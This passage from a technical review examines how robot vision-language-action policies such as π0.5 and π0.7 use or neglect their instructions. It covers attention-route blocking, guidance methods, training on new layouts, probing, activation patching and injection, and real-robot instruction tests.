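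In PaliGemma, the VLM underneath all three π models, attention from an object's name in the instruction follows the object when it moves. The same happens in π0.5. When the researchers moved the wine bottle, the share of the name's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine moved objects, attention on the object averaged 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named it, and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In π0 and π0-FAST, the name's attention on the object stayed near the image average. The base models already differed in this way, so fine-tuning on LIBERO didn't create the difference.

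Because attention is only a rough guide to influence, the researchers also blocked the two routes by which the instruction can reach the movement:

1. On the image route, the image tokens take in the instruction, and the tokens that generate the action then read the image tokens.
2. On the direct route, the action tokens read the instruction themselves.

Blocking a route means setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, while the images and the instruction stay the same. If π0.5 makes no use of what the image route carries, blocking that route should leave the number of reaches unchanged. If the direct route pulls the arm towards the old place, blocking it should increase the number. The researchers ran 200 trials per condition with moved objects, using the stricter count:

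| Route blocked | Reached the object | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks can exceed reaches because the stricter count leaves out two of the five tasks.)

So π0.5 does use information about where the object is, but the direct route often overrides it. Blocking the direct route raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81 without any training. A repeat with 250 trials per condition showed the same pattern, with 35 reaches normally, 0 without the image route and 71 without the direct route.

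In the original scenes, blocking the direct route hardly mattered (199 reaches in 200 trials). Without the image route, π0.5 still reached the object in 213 of 250 trials, so either route is usually enough when the object hasn't moved.

Another experiment shows more clearly that the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens carries a remembered place. The researchers moved the orange juice and gave the image tokens the correct instruction, but gave the action tokens an instruction for a second object. The gripper closed at the second object's old place in 16 of 50 trials. It never did so when the action tokens received the orange juice instruction or no instruction.

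The two routes don't divide neatly into a good one and a bad one, though. With both blocked, π0.5's gripper still closed at the old place in 86 of 200 trials, so the look of the scene must also draw the arm there. In π0, blocking the direct route changed almost nothing, and the gripper closed at the old place in 198 of 200 trials. The direct route is also direct only in its last step, because its instruction tokens have already taken in information from the image.

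### Pathway-Separated Guidance

Zhang and colleagues turned the two blocks into a way of steering the robot. At each step in generating a movement, Pathway-Separated Guidance computes π0.5's predicted velocity v three times: normally, with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the object names, and with the action tokens unable to read the instruction. The differences measure what each route contributes:

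v_g = v − v(no names in the image tokens)

v_d = v − v(no direct route)

The method then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where a = 5 and b = 1. This removes the contribution of the direct route and multiplies that of the image route. It applies only to the motion of the arm and leaves the opening and closing of the gripper alone. It needs no training and no information about where the object is.

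Suppose, with invented numbers, that the object has moved from the left (negative) to the right (positive). The normal velocity is −3. Without the names in the image tokens it would be −4, so v_g = −3 − (−4) = +1. Without the direct route it would be 0, so v_d = −3 − 0 = −3. The method gives −3 + 5 × 1 − 1 × (−3) = +5, and the arm goes right.

Counterfactual Action Guidance, which Fang and colleagues designed to strengthen the whole instruction, would do the opposite here. If the two contributions add up, the velocity without an instruction is −3 − (1 − 3) = −1. Guidance at strength 1.5 then gives −1 + 1.5 × (−3 + 1) = −4, so the arm moves toward the old place faster than before.

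π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials normally, but in only 5 with Counterfactual Action Guidance. Most of its other grasps were of the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. Guidance raised reaches for the orange juice from 14 to 47 of 50, so its effect depends on which route is stronger for a given object.

| Test | π0.5 | With Counterfactual Action Guidance | With Pathway-Separated Guidance |
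|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Object suite: reached | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Position, Object suite: completed | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Position, three suites: reached | 62.6% | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| LIBERO-CF, Object suite: reached | 7.4% | 13.6% | 28.4% |
| LIBERO-CF, Object suite: completed | 5.6% | 8.4% | 12.8% |
| Original LIBERO: completed | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

The researchers chose a and b partly using tasks and starting layouts that also appear in these tests. The gain is somewhat smaller on Object trials that share neither the tasks nor the layouts, where reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%.

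The results behind the average also vary widely by object. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, while the robot never reached the moved BBQ sauce, ketchup or salad dressing with or without the method. For the BBQ sauce, the name's attention barely favors the right object, so amplifying it does not help. π0 has the same problem with objects in general. With the method, it reached the named object in 6 of 500 trials and completed no tasks.

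Long distances remain hard too. For LIBERO-Goal objects moved more than 30 cm, the method raised the share of trials in which the arm reached the object from 24% to 50%, but raised task success only from 6% to 13%. When the researchers replaced v_g with a push towards the object's true position, the arm reached it in 81% of trials but completed the task in only 18%, so going to the wrong place can't be the only cause of failure at that distance.

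Training can do more than this kind of steering. The version of π0.5 that Zhan and colleagues trained on paraphrases reached the moved object in 78.8% of trials on the Object suite and completed 54.8% of the tasks. But a model that follows changed instructions better doesn't necessarily reach moved objects more often. Xu and colleagues' *APT* reached the requested object slightly more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%), but less often when the objects moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

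### Practising the same request in different layouts

Chen and colleagues studied what the robot does when it gets a changed request wrong. They altered the instruction or the layout in 381 trials, and an annotator compared each video with the original task, the requested task and the other practised tasks. A second annotator labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first on 91% of them about whether the robot had reverted to a practised movement.

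π0.5 carried out the original task in 52% of the trials and a different practised task in 15%. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved without any coherent aim in only 4%. For GR00T N1.7, 73% of the trials showed practised movements and 14% the right one. These shares depend on which changes the researchers chose to make. Without two kinds of change that could leave the old movement valid, the share of practised movements for π0.5 rises to 87%.

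In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, the researchers changed several parts of the instruction at once, and π0.5 carried out another of its training tasks in 21 of 30 trials. This supports the lookup explanation, because a policy that ignored its instruction would not be expected to switch tasks when the instruction changed.

If the cause is that each instruction always goes with the same movement, the remedy is to practise the same instruction in layouts that call for different movements. Glossop and colleagues had done the reverse by adding new instructions to the same image. Chen and colleagues mirrored or shifted the scenes in LIBERO's demonstrations, transformed the path of the gripper to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the runs that succeeded. In each training update, they then paired a demonstration with its counterpart. They call this Equivariant Counterfactual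 Training. The table shows π0.5's success after objects traded places, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| With new layouts | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% |
| With new layouts, in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% |

All three versions trained for the same length of time, so the new layouts account for most of the improvement. The researchers also raised the share of the original demonstrations from 25% to 100%, but success after a swap hardly changed on three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object.

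The new layouts also have to look different to the camera. In an early attempt on the Object suite, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The policy then had two different movements for what looked like the same scene, and its success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

They repeated the comparison on a real arm that had to put one of four objects in a box. They trained each policy on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread evenly over four. With the objects and the box in positions not used in training, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. The four-layout policy succeeded in 30 of 40, or 35 with paired training. This is strong evidence that the layouts matter more than the number of demonstrations.

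Under both training methods, the policy's behavior still depended on what it had needed to learn from its training data. In LIBERO-Spatial, the object to pick up is always the same black bowl. After training with the new layouts, the robot carried out the old placement in 3 of 30 trials when the instruction gave a new destination, down from 29. But when the instruction named a different object, the robot usually still picked up the bowl.

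## Measurements and interventions inside the network

When someone asks a policy for butter and the arm takes the soup, the word "butter" may have disappeared somewhere in the network, or it may have survived without affecting the arm. Researchers can look for it in the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from its input to a movement. They mainly use three methods:

- Probing trains a simple classifier to predict something from saved activations, such as which object the instruction named. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information.
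- Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations at one place from one run into the other. If the output changes, the activations at that place can influence it.
- Activation injection extends patching to a whole episode. At every step of task B, activations saved during task A overwrite the network's own.

A probe can find information that the policy doesn't use to choose a movement. Grant and colleagues came close to demonstrating this in π0.5. Their probe distinguished four LIBERO-Goal tasks with 72% accuracy from the action expert's last layer, and it relied most on 20 of the layer's 1,024 values. When they copied those 20 values from one task into another, the robot still completed its original task every time for three pairs of tasks and 67% of the time for a fourth. Copying all 1,024 values reduced success to zero on four of five pairs. The policy may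 not use the 20 values to select the task, or 20 values may be too few to change its behavior, since copying 15 values associated with the direction of movement had just as little effect.

### Instructions that survive in the network

Grant and colleagues report that probes on the late layers of all five VLAs could identify the kind of prompt (normal, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy, even where the prompt barely changed the robot's behaviour. Their detailed results include this accuracy only for π0.5 (99.3%). For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, they list how accurately a probe identifies the task, which it might do from the image. Telling an empty prompt from a full sentence is also easy, and a probe could do it even if the network had not processed the sentence's meaning.

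*Encoded but Not in Control* tested policies in LIBERO-Object scenes by asking for a different object, visible and within reach, instead of the original target. π0.5 headed for the requested object in 13.0% of trials and for the original one in 86.5%. GR00T N1.7 headed for the requested object in 1.3%. On a real robot, π0.5 headed for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%. Yet probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from activations at the instruction's word positions.

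The probe result rules out the explanation that fine-tuning erased the object's name, but little else. Every instruction had the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so only the name differed, and any network that carries its input words forward would pass. The probe doesn't test whether the network has connected the name with an object in the image.

The same researchers also compared π0.5 before and after fine-tuning, using 60 combinations of scene and instruction. Before fine-tuning, the instruction's activations clustered by the object it named. Afterwards, the middle-layer activations clustered mostly by scene. When the researchers split the activations into 12 components, every component from the second layer on depended more on the scene and less on the named object after fine-tuning. This matches the pattern expected from a scene shortcut learned from narrow data, although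 the researchers don't claim that the change caused the failures.

Their finding that instruction tokens contribute little to the action is open to question. For π0.5, the share was 26–28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin, and a quarter is a lot for one short sentence among hundreds of image tokens. π0.5's image tokens also carry information from the instruction, which this method counts as vision's contribution. Even a large share wouldn't show that the instruction determines the action. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that one internal stream in Motus, a model that predicts video as well as actions, received a lot of attention, but the stream's instruction-dependent content didn't drive the differences in action.

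A variable that researchers can read and change inside the network may not control the arm. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) examined G0.5, a VLA that produces both words and movements. The researchers used a tool to translate the model's internal activations into words, then edited those activations. The edits changed what the model wrote but not where it reached. The researchers used only 35 reaching samples and measured predicted movements without running a robot.

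### Which words change the predicted movement

Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to find which changes to an instruction have an effect. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered the text in the five ways described earlier, from substituting synonyms to removing the text. At each layer, they measured how the error in the predicted movement depended on the altered activations.

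π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both responded weakly when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as substituting a synonym. Both models responded strongly to an empty instruction and especially to a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left". π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, while GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to nouns.

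The policies' response to direction words is evidence that the words influence movement, even in a suite whose scenes usually reveal the task, but not that the policies understand "left". Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy would show an error whether it correctly switched to the other plate or became confused.

Most of these results also depend on an approximation. Patching each layer separately takes a great many runs, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the slope of the error M:

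effect ≈ (a_clean − a_altered) · ∇M

Here a_clean and a_altered are the activations with the original and the altered instruction. The estimate is accurate only if the error changes roughly linearly between them. The estimates agreed closely with direct patching for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but showed no significant agreement for π0.5 (0.09). When the directions in the instruction were reversed, the two methods disagreed about whether π0.5's error went up or down. Direct patching also found large effects of direction in π0.5, so the model's sensitivity to direction is probably real, but the estimates of where in the network it arises are unreliable.

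### Blocking the instruction in familiar scenes

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked attention between parts of π0.5, much as Zhang and colleagues did with moved objects, but left the objects in their usual places. Each cell gives the success rate over 200 trials:

| What they blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
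| Action tokens reading the text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Images and text reading each other | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

With both blocks in place, the instruction can't affect the robot's movement. The scores in that row are within 11 points of those Fang and colleagues measured after deleting the text, which suggests that the blocks work as intended.

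On Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, π0.5 did just as well when its action tokens had no direct access to the text, so the instruction information in the image tokens is enough to select the task. Because the visual route also carries the instruction, π0.5's dependence on that route does not support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that this dependence limits the role of language.

Oddly, success on Long was zero when images and text were cut off from each other, but 71.5% when the action tokens were also cut off from the text. Text processed without the image apparently disrupts the arm, so this disruption, rather than the loss of the instruction, may explain part of the drop in the third row. The instruction's words also explain little of the 39% in the second row. The text includes a start marker and a newline, and blocking the instruction's words alone lowered success by only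 1.3 points on average.

OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every trial on all four suites when its action tokens couldn't attend to the text tokens. Its image tokens come before the text tokens in the sequence and can't attend to them, so the action tokens can get the instruction only from the text tokens. A route's importance in one VLA is therefore weak evidence of its importance in another.

### Replaying one task in another task's scene

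In their best-known experiment, Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's activations represent a task, such as picking up the soup, or a path to a fixed place. They recorded activations in π0.5's action expert while it did task A. Then they put the robot in scene B with the instruction for task B, and at every step replaced the activations in the expert's last two layers with the recorded ones. They reasoned that a policy that represents the task would adapt its movements to scene B, while one that replays coordinates would follow the path from task A.

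They scored the outcome by comparing directions of movement. Let s_A be the similarity between the robot's action and the recorded action from task A, the injected task, and s_B its similarity to a normal action from task B, the instructed task. Task A wins if s_A − s_B is above 0.05, and task B wins if it is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie, which the main score leaves out. For example, similarities of 0.80 and 0.60 count as a win for A, while 0.71 and 0.69 are a tie.

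| Policy | Injected task wins, ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | – |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

π0.5's score comes from 1,968 episodes and hardly any ties. For X-VLA, 60% of the comparisons were ties, so its 99.8% describes only the other 40%. GR00T N1.5's score depends heavily on the measure. When Grant and colleagues compared the velocity of the gripper and included ties, it fell to 6.7%.

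SmolVLA's 52.1% combines injections into the action expert, which succeeded 78.6% of the time, with injections into the VLM, which succeeded 25.6% of the time. The researchers also overwrote only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, because of how its software runs. Its lower score may therefore reflect a weaker intervention as much as a different kind of policy.

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has motor programs tied to absolute coordinates. Their control experiment shows that the content of the recorded activations matters. Random activations of the same size made the robot fail, but its movements resembled task A's more than task B's in only 45.5% of 200 episodes, about chance level. However, overwriting the last layers leaves the policy no opportunity to adapt, which weakens the conclusion about absolute coordinates.

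π0.5 builds each movement by adding ten predicted steps to random noise. Write ε_A for that noise in task A and a_A for the finished movement. The ten steps must add up to a_A − ε_A. If the recording replaces the last layers, it fixes all ten steps, so in scene B the result is

a = ε_B + (a_A − ε_A)

This formula does not depend on the image or the instruction in scene B. If the starting noise is also the same, then a = a_A, and the robot repeats the recorded action exactly. Grant and colleagues derived this and confirmed it in simulation. A policy with a perfect separable goal would give the same result, because the injection replaces the policy's decision after the policy has made it. The 99.6% figure is therefore very weak evidence that π0.5 normally works from stored coordinates.

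Some other results fit this reading. After π0.5 was fine-tuned on a tenth of the demonstrations, the injected task still won in all 54 episodes. When the researchers played the recorded steps in random order, it won in 87% of 54 episodes, so a high score doesn't require the robot to follow A's path in sequence.

A partial injection mixes the recording with π0.5's own activations, so some of the live computation remains. When the researchers used a quarter of the recording, the policy made A's movement in 4 of 35 episodes. When they used half, it did so in 34 of 35. But this still mixes two nearly finished movements at the end of the network. Injecting into an early layer and letting the later layers use the new image would be a much better test of what the policy has represented.

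### The recording on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks, including stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected the block-stacking recording under the toy instruction, the robot went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected the toy recording under the block-stacking instruction, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials and failed in the rest because it had trouble grasping the toy. In 49 trials without injection, it never did the other task.

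They then moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded coordinates and closed on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

When π0.5 ran without the injection on the same task's instruction, it went to the displaced object. So the policy used its cameras to adjust for a move of this size, and the injected recording prevented it from doing so. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually follows an object shifted by 10 cm. The 50 out of 50 result is therefore an effect of the injected recording, not evidence that an ordinary π0.5 ignores where objects are.

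### Restoring a task without its instruction

In the same study, Grant and colleagues ran a less publicized experiment that deserves at least as much weight. They edited the vision-language side of the network and let everything after the edit run normally, so the robot could still respond to its cameras.

In an earlier, cruder test of the idea, researchers gave π0.5 an empty instruction and copied in all of its VLM's activations from a run with the correct instruction. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6% to 80%. The researchers present this as evidence that vision dominates, but the test reveals little because the copied activations carried the instruction's influence too.

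In the more careful version, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and changed the activations at a single layer, usually only at the positions of the instruction's words. They tried three edits:

1. A patch replaces the activations with their average under the true instruction.
2. A gap edit adds the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, calculated separately for each position.
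3. A direction edit adds the same vector at every position.

If h is the activation at one position, d is a vector of length 1 pointing from the filler towards the true instruction, and ρ sets the strength, the third edit is

h → h + ρ · |h| · d

The patch nearly puts the instruction back, so its success isn't surprising (137 of 150 episodes for π0.5). The direction edit is more interesting, because one vector has to stand in for a whole sentence. The table shows the direction edit for π0.5 and the gap edit for the others, as successes on the chosen task:

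| Policy | True instruction | Filler | Filler with edit | With a random edit | With another task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 139 of 150 | 12 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 |
| X-VLA | 86 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
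| OpenVLA-OFT | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The edit worked in four of the five architectures. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate VLM side. The controls are good, because an equally large change in a random direction, or one taken from another task, didn't help.

Models encode task information in different forms. Editing along a single direction worked in π0.5 but failed in all 150 episodes in SmolVLA, which needs a different change at each position. In X-VLA, information from the instruction spreads into the image tokens early, so the edit has to cover those tokens too. In π0.5, a pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed, but later edits at layers 2 and 5 worked. Information from the instruction has probably already reached the rest of the network by layer 9.

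This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows both that the activations contain information about the task and that changing them changes what the robot does. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the edit has limits. They calculated it from runs in the same scene, and it restores a task that the policy could already do there. They also did not test it against a competing instruction.

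### A goal or a selector

Wentworth's proposal for aligning AI systems, described in the first section, was to find a system's internal target and replace it. Grant and colleagues' edit looks like a small version of this. But finding a variable that sets the task isn't enough to show that a robot has an internal target, because a robot that only chooses among stored movements would also have such a variable.

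Jiang and colleagues trained a small network on task numbers, and it looks up a list of values for each task. Replacing one task's list with another's would make the robot switch tasks. The list only selects among tasks that the network has practised, and it needn't contain anything about what the task's object looks like.

Grant and colleagues ran most of their edits on LIBERO-Goal, where the objects are in their training places, so a selector and a separable goal would produce the same successes. The π0.5 results are also ambiguous because an edit to the instruction at layer 2 feeds both of the routes that Zhang and colleagues blocked. The movement could have come from the image route or from the direct route with its remembered places.

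*VLAs Are Confined Yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Tasks* (Quanyi Li, 2026), a study of π0, supports a less rigid version of the selector view. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, Li averaged the activations at the text positions for each of two tasks and interpolated between the averages. The robot then chained the two behaviours into a task it hadn't been trained on. So stored movements can be combined, and a policy may be able to do more than its instructions can elicit. But Li also found that π0 uses an instruction shortcut, mapping an object's name to the place where the object stood in the demonstrations, so it can perform a new task by joining two remembered movements without having to look for anything.

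The best evidence for something more like a goal comes from real robots with broader training data. Swann and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 on the DROID robot setup in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning. According to Grant and colleagues, strengthening or weakening such features changed which object the robot chose when it had no instruction. DROID's recordings come from many rooms and tables, so the robot is less likely than in LIBERO to be relying on a remembered place for each object.

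However, features can be specific to a few recordings, so *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures how many episodes a feature appears in, how often it activates, how long it stays active and how strongly it activates. A feature that responds to cups in hundreds of rooms is more likely to represent part of a goal than one that appears only at the start of a single practised task.

Researchers could test this directly by moving the object before applying the edit. They could calculate the edit for "butter" with the butter at the front right, move the butter to the back left, replace the instruction with filler and apply the edit. If the arm goes to the back left, the policy combines the edited variable with what it sees, as it would a goal. If the arm goes to the front right, the variable selects a stored destination. The move would have to be large, and another object should take the butter's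 old place, because π0.5 can follow small shifts while still reaching for the wrong object.

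## Robot trials where the instruction contradicts or extends the training data

If narrow fine-tuning is the main reason policies repeat old tasks, a policy with broad training and no fine-tuning should follow instructions better. The strongest evidence for this comes from π0.7, a model Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues report that it followed instructions in homes outside its training data and could do practised chores in reverse (*π0.7*, 2026).

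### What the prompt contains

π0.7 combines a 4-billion-parameter VLM, Google's Gemma 3, with an action expert of 860 million parameters. Earlier π models received camera images and a short text. π0.7 can also receive:

- detailed subtask text, which names the next step ("open the fridge door") as well as the overall request ("clean the kitchen")
- episode metadata, which gives the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment
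- subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the step

The developers can train on clumsy and failed attempts, including recordings of their earlier models, because the metadata let the policy learn which behaviour goes with which label. At run time, the developers always request quality 5 and no mistakes.

Doing the wrong step is labeled as a mistake, which could matter a lot for instruction following. Suppose someone told a robot to take the cup and it took the plate. The label lets the policy learn that "cup" and "no mistake" together mean taking the cup, instead of learning from this recording that "cup" sometimes goes with taking the plate. Ai and colleagues didn't test this effect separately. Their main test of metadata used laundry folding, where adding lower-quality recordings improved the model with metadata but could make the model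 without it worse.

π0.7's developers randomly drop parts of the prompt during training so that the policy can work with any subset. Only 25% of the training examples include subgoal images, and 30% of those lack the subtask text. All the metadata are missing in 15% of examples, and each metadata item is separately dropped 5% of the time. By this description, the prompt lacks subtask text only when it includes a subgoal image, which shows the intended result. When Fang and colleagues randomly removed the instruction from π0.5's training, the policy learned to choose the task from the scene. π0.7's training encourages this less, because the image still shows what to do when the text is missing.

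At run time, a second model with 14 billion parameters generates the subgoal images. Ai and colleagues built this "world model" from BAGEL, which generates and edits images. It takes the current camera images, the subtask text and the metadata, and generates an image of how the scene should look when the subtask is finished. It generates a new image whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. This takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

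### Instructions in unfamiliar rooms

The broadest test took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received a sequence of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying items, using furniture or cleaning up a spill. Ai and colleagues measured the share of all instructions that the robot followed.

The design rules out most simple shortcuts. The rooms were messy and offered many possible tasks, so a policy that ignored its instructions would rarely do the right one by chance. The instruction also changed several times in the same room, so a policy that repeated one task would fail most of the sequence. In a kitchen that wasn't in its training data, a policy can't rely on a memorized location for the sponge, although it might still use the general pattern that sponges are usually near the sink.

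The next test was at an office desk. Some requests, such as "put the spoon to the left of the fork", resembled the training labels. Others used unusual references, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" or "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". These require the policy to work out which object is meant, because they describe the object without naming it.

The paper's text doesn't include exact scores for the instruction tests or the number of robot trials, so the table describes the comparisons in words. Dashes mark comparisons that the text doesn't describe.

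| Test | π0.5 and π0.6 | π0.7 | π0.7 with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in unseen homes | Clearly worse | High success | – |
| Ordinary requests at the desk | Succeed | Succeeds | – |
| Unusual references at the desk | Clearly worse | Better | Better still |
| Dishes in the trash, trash in the dish bin | Struggle | Clearly better | – |
| Food from the microwave to the fridge | Struggle | Falls short | Succeeds |
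| Coached work with kitchen appliances | Very poor | Much better | Better still |
| Short new tasks | – | Strong | About the same |

In the ordinary desk requests, π0.5 could put a spoon on either side of a fork when told to, although its LIBERO versions often failed when only the destination changed. The desk requests were close to its training labels and therefore easier, but the result fits the view that narrow fine-tuning causes much of the instruction neglect.

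### Chores in reverse

Two tests required the opposite of what the training data showed. In the data, "bussing" a table means putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. Ai and colleagues told the robot to do the reverse with 12 objects: seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of trash. The robot earned a point for each object it put in the requested bin.

A robot that followed its habit perfectly would score 0, and one that chose bins at random would average 6. A score well above 6 would mean that the instruction had changed where the robot put the objects. New destinations were among π0.5's worst weaknesses in LangGap, so an improvement here would matter. Without the exact score, though, it's hard to tell how much better π0.7 did than random sorting.

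In the other test, the robot had to take a plate of food out of the microwave and put it in the fridge. The developers had collected demonstrations of moving food from the fridge to the microwave but none of the reverse. This score is harder to interpret because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the demonstrated task also involves, and only two are for moving the plate. A robot that opened and closed both doors without touching the plate would score 67%.

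Some of the steps were probably also familiar. The training labels shown in the paper include "close the microwave" and one for putting ketchup in the fridge. The paper also lists this task among those that a person coached step by step. If the robot had the same help in the main comparison, the person supplied the order of the ordinary steps, and that order accounted for much of the reversal.

Ai and colleagues conclude that π0.7 follows its instructions closely enough to overcome the bias in the data. That conclusion is too strong for the microwave task, because they also write that the generated subgoal images were critical for success there. With words alone, the policy evidently didn't overcome the bias reliably.

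### When the words become a picture

With subgoal images, the instruction can reach the movement in two ways. Write l′ for the subtask text, g for a subgoal image, and w for the model that draws it. The probability of a movement is then

P(a | o, l′) = Σ π(a | o, l′, g) · w(g | o, l′)

where the sum runs over the possible images. The words enter once through the policy π and once through w. Even if π ignored l′ completely, changing the words would still change the picture and therefore the movement.

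At the soup table, for example, the instruction "put the butter in the basket" would make the world model draw the butter in the basket. A policy that had never learned the word "butter" could still compare the picture with the current scene and make the movement that turns the scene into the one pictured. Ai and colleagues describe roughly the same job for a policy given a subgoal image, which is to infer the action between a current frame and a future one.

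Policies may be much less likely to neglect pictures than words because every recording, whatever its task, can teach a policy to make the scene look like a later frame. A word such as "microwave" accompanies only some recordings, often with the same few movements. Octo also did better with goal images than with language, though its goal images were photographs, not images another model generated from the instruction.

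So the microwave result weakens the claim that the policy itself takes its goal from language. It supports the claim that, in the system as a whole, a person can change only the words and the robot will use its existing skills for a different result. The system depends on the world model to interpret the request correctly. Ai and colleagues credit the world model's pretraining on web images for the success on the microwave task, and they think it also helps the system understand the unusual references at the desk.

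The reversed bussing and unusual reference trials are better evidence that π0.7's policy uses language directly, because it improved on its predecessors in those trials without the pictures. A more direct test would give the policy text specifying one object and a picture specifying another, then record where the gripper goes. This would show how much the policy relies on text and on pictures when they conflict.

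### Coaching the robot through a new task

Ai and colleagues also tested tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data. The short tasks included pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping headphones with a cloth and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 did these without further training, and did about as well when given only words as when also given generated images. RT-2's developers had found no ability to perform new motions in their model, so this is an advance in skill. It may be weaker evidence of instruction following, because a French press with its plunger up already suggests what to do.

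π0.7 needed help with longer tasks. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), when the model was told to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with steps such as "open the air fryer with the left hand" and "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand". The developers also coached it through unloading the air fryer and toasting a bagel. The earlier models mostly failed to follow the coaching.

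π0.5's formula splits a task into choosing a subtask and carrying it out. Coaching gives the first part to a person. The results are therefore evidence that π0.7 can follow short instructions in a situation where it has no practised routine, but not that it can work out for itself what "load the air fryer" involves.

The developers added that second ability without new recordings of movement. They used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that writes the steps for π0.7 to carry out. On five tasks, including the reversed microwave task, this automatic version did roughly as well as live coaching. The robot learned a new sequence of instructions and kept the same motor skills, which is consistent with the steps working as separable goals.

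The wording may still matter a great deal. The newsletter SavvyMonk reports that the first air fryer runs succeeded about 5% of the time, before the researchers spent about half an hour refining their explanation of the task. The figure is second-hand, but it fits Watts and Cui's finding that rephrasing an instruction can bring out skills a policy already has.

### How new the tasks were

Ai and colleagues write that it is "difficult for us to quantify how novel the test instructions are" because the training data are so broad. They chose unusual references partly for this reason. In their discussion, they add that skills related to the "unseen" tasks may be in the data under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

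The air fryer test shows how hard it is to check whether a task is new to a model. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, and others in the DROID dataset. The company describes them as quite different from its test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in a DROID video the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close in structure to loading a sweet potato.

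The Decoder's objection is a good reason not to call the task wholly new. It is a weaker argument that π0.7 simply recalled a movement. A different robot had to handle a different object in a different place, so replaying the DROID arm's path wouldn't have worked. Ai and colleagues argue that compositional generalization is essentially recombining familiar parts, and that it hardly matters in practice whether a behaviour is truly new. That's mostly right for someone who wants a robot to load an air fryer, but novelty matters more for predicting what the robot will do with a request whose parts it hasn't practised.

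The reversed chores avoid some of this difficulty. A tester only needs to show that the training data favour putting plates in the dish bin strongly enough for habit and instruction to conflict. They don't need to prove that the robot has never put a plate in a trash bin.

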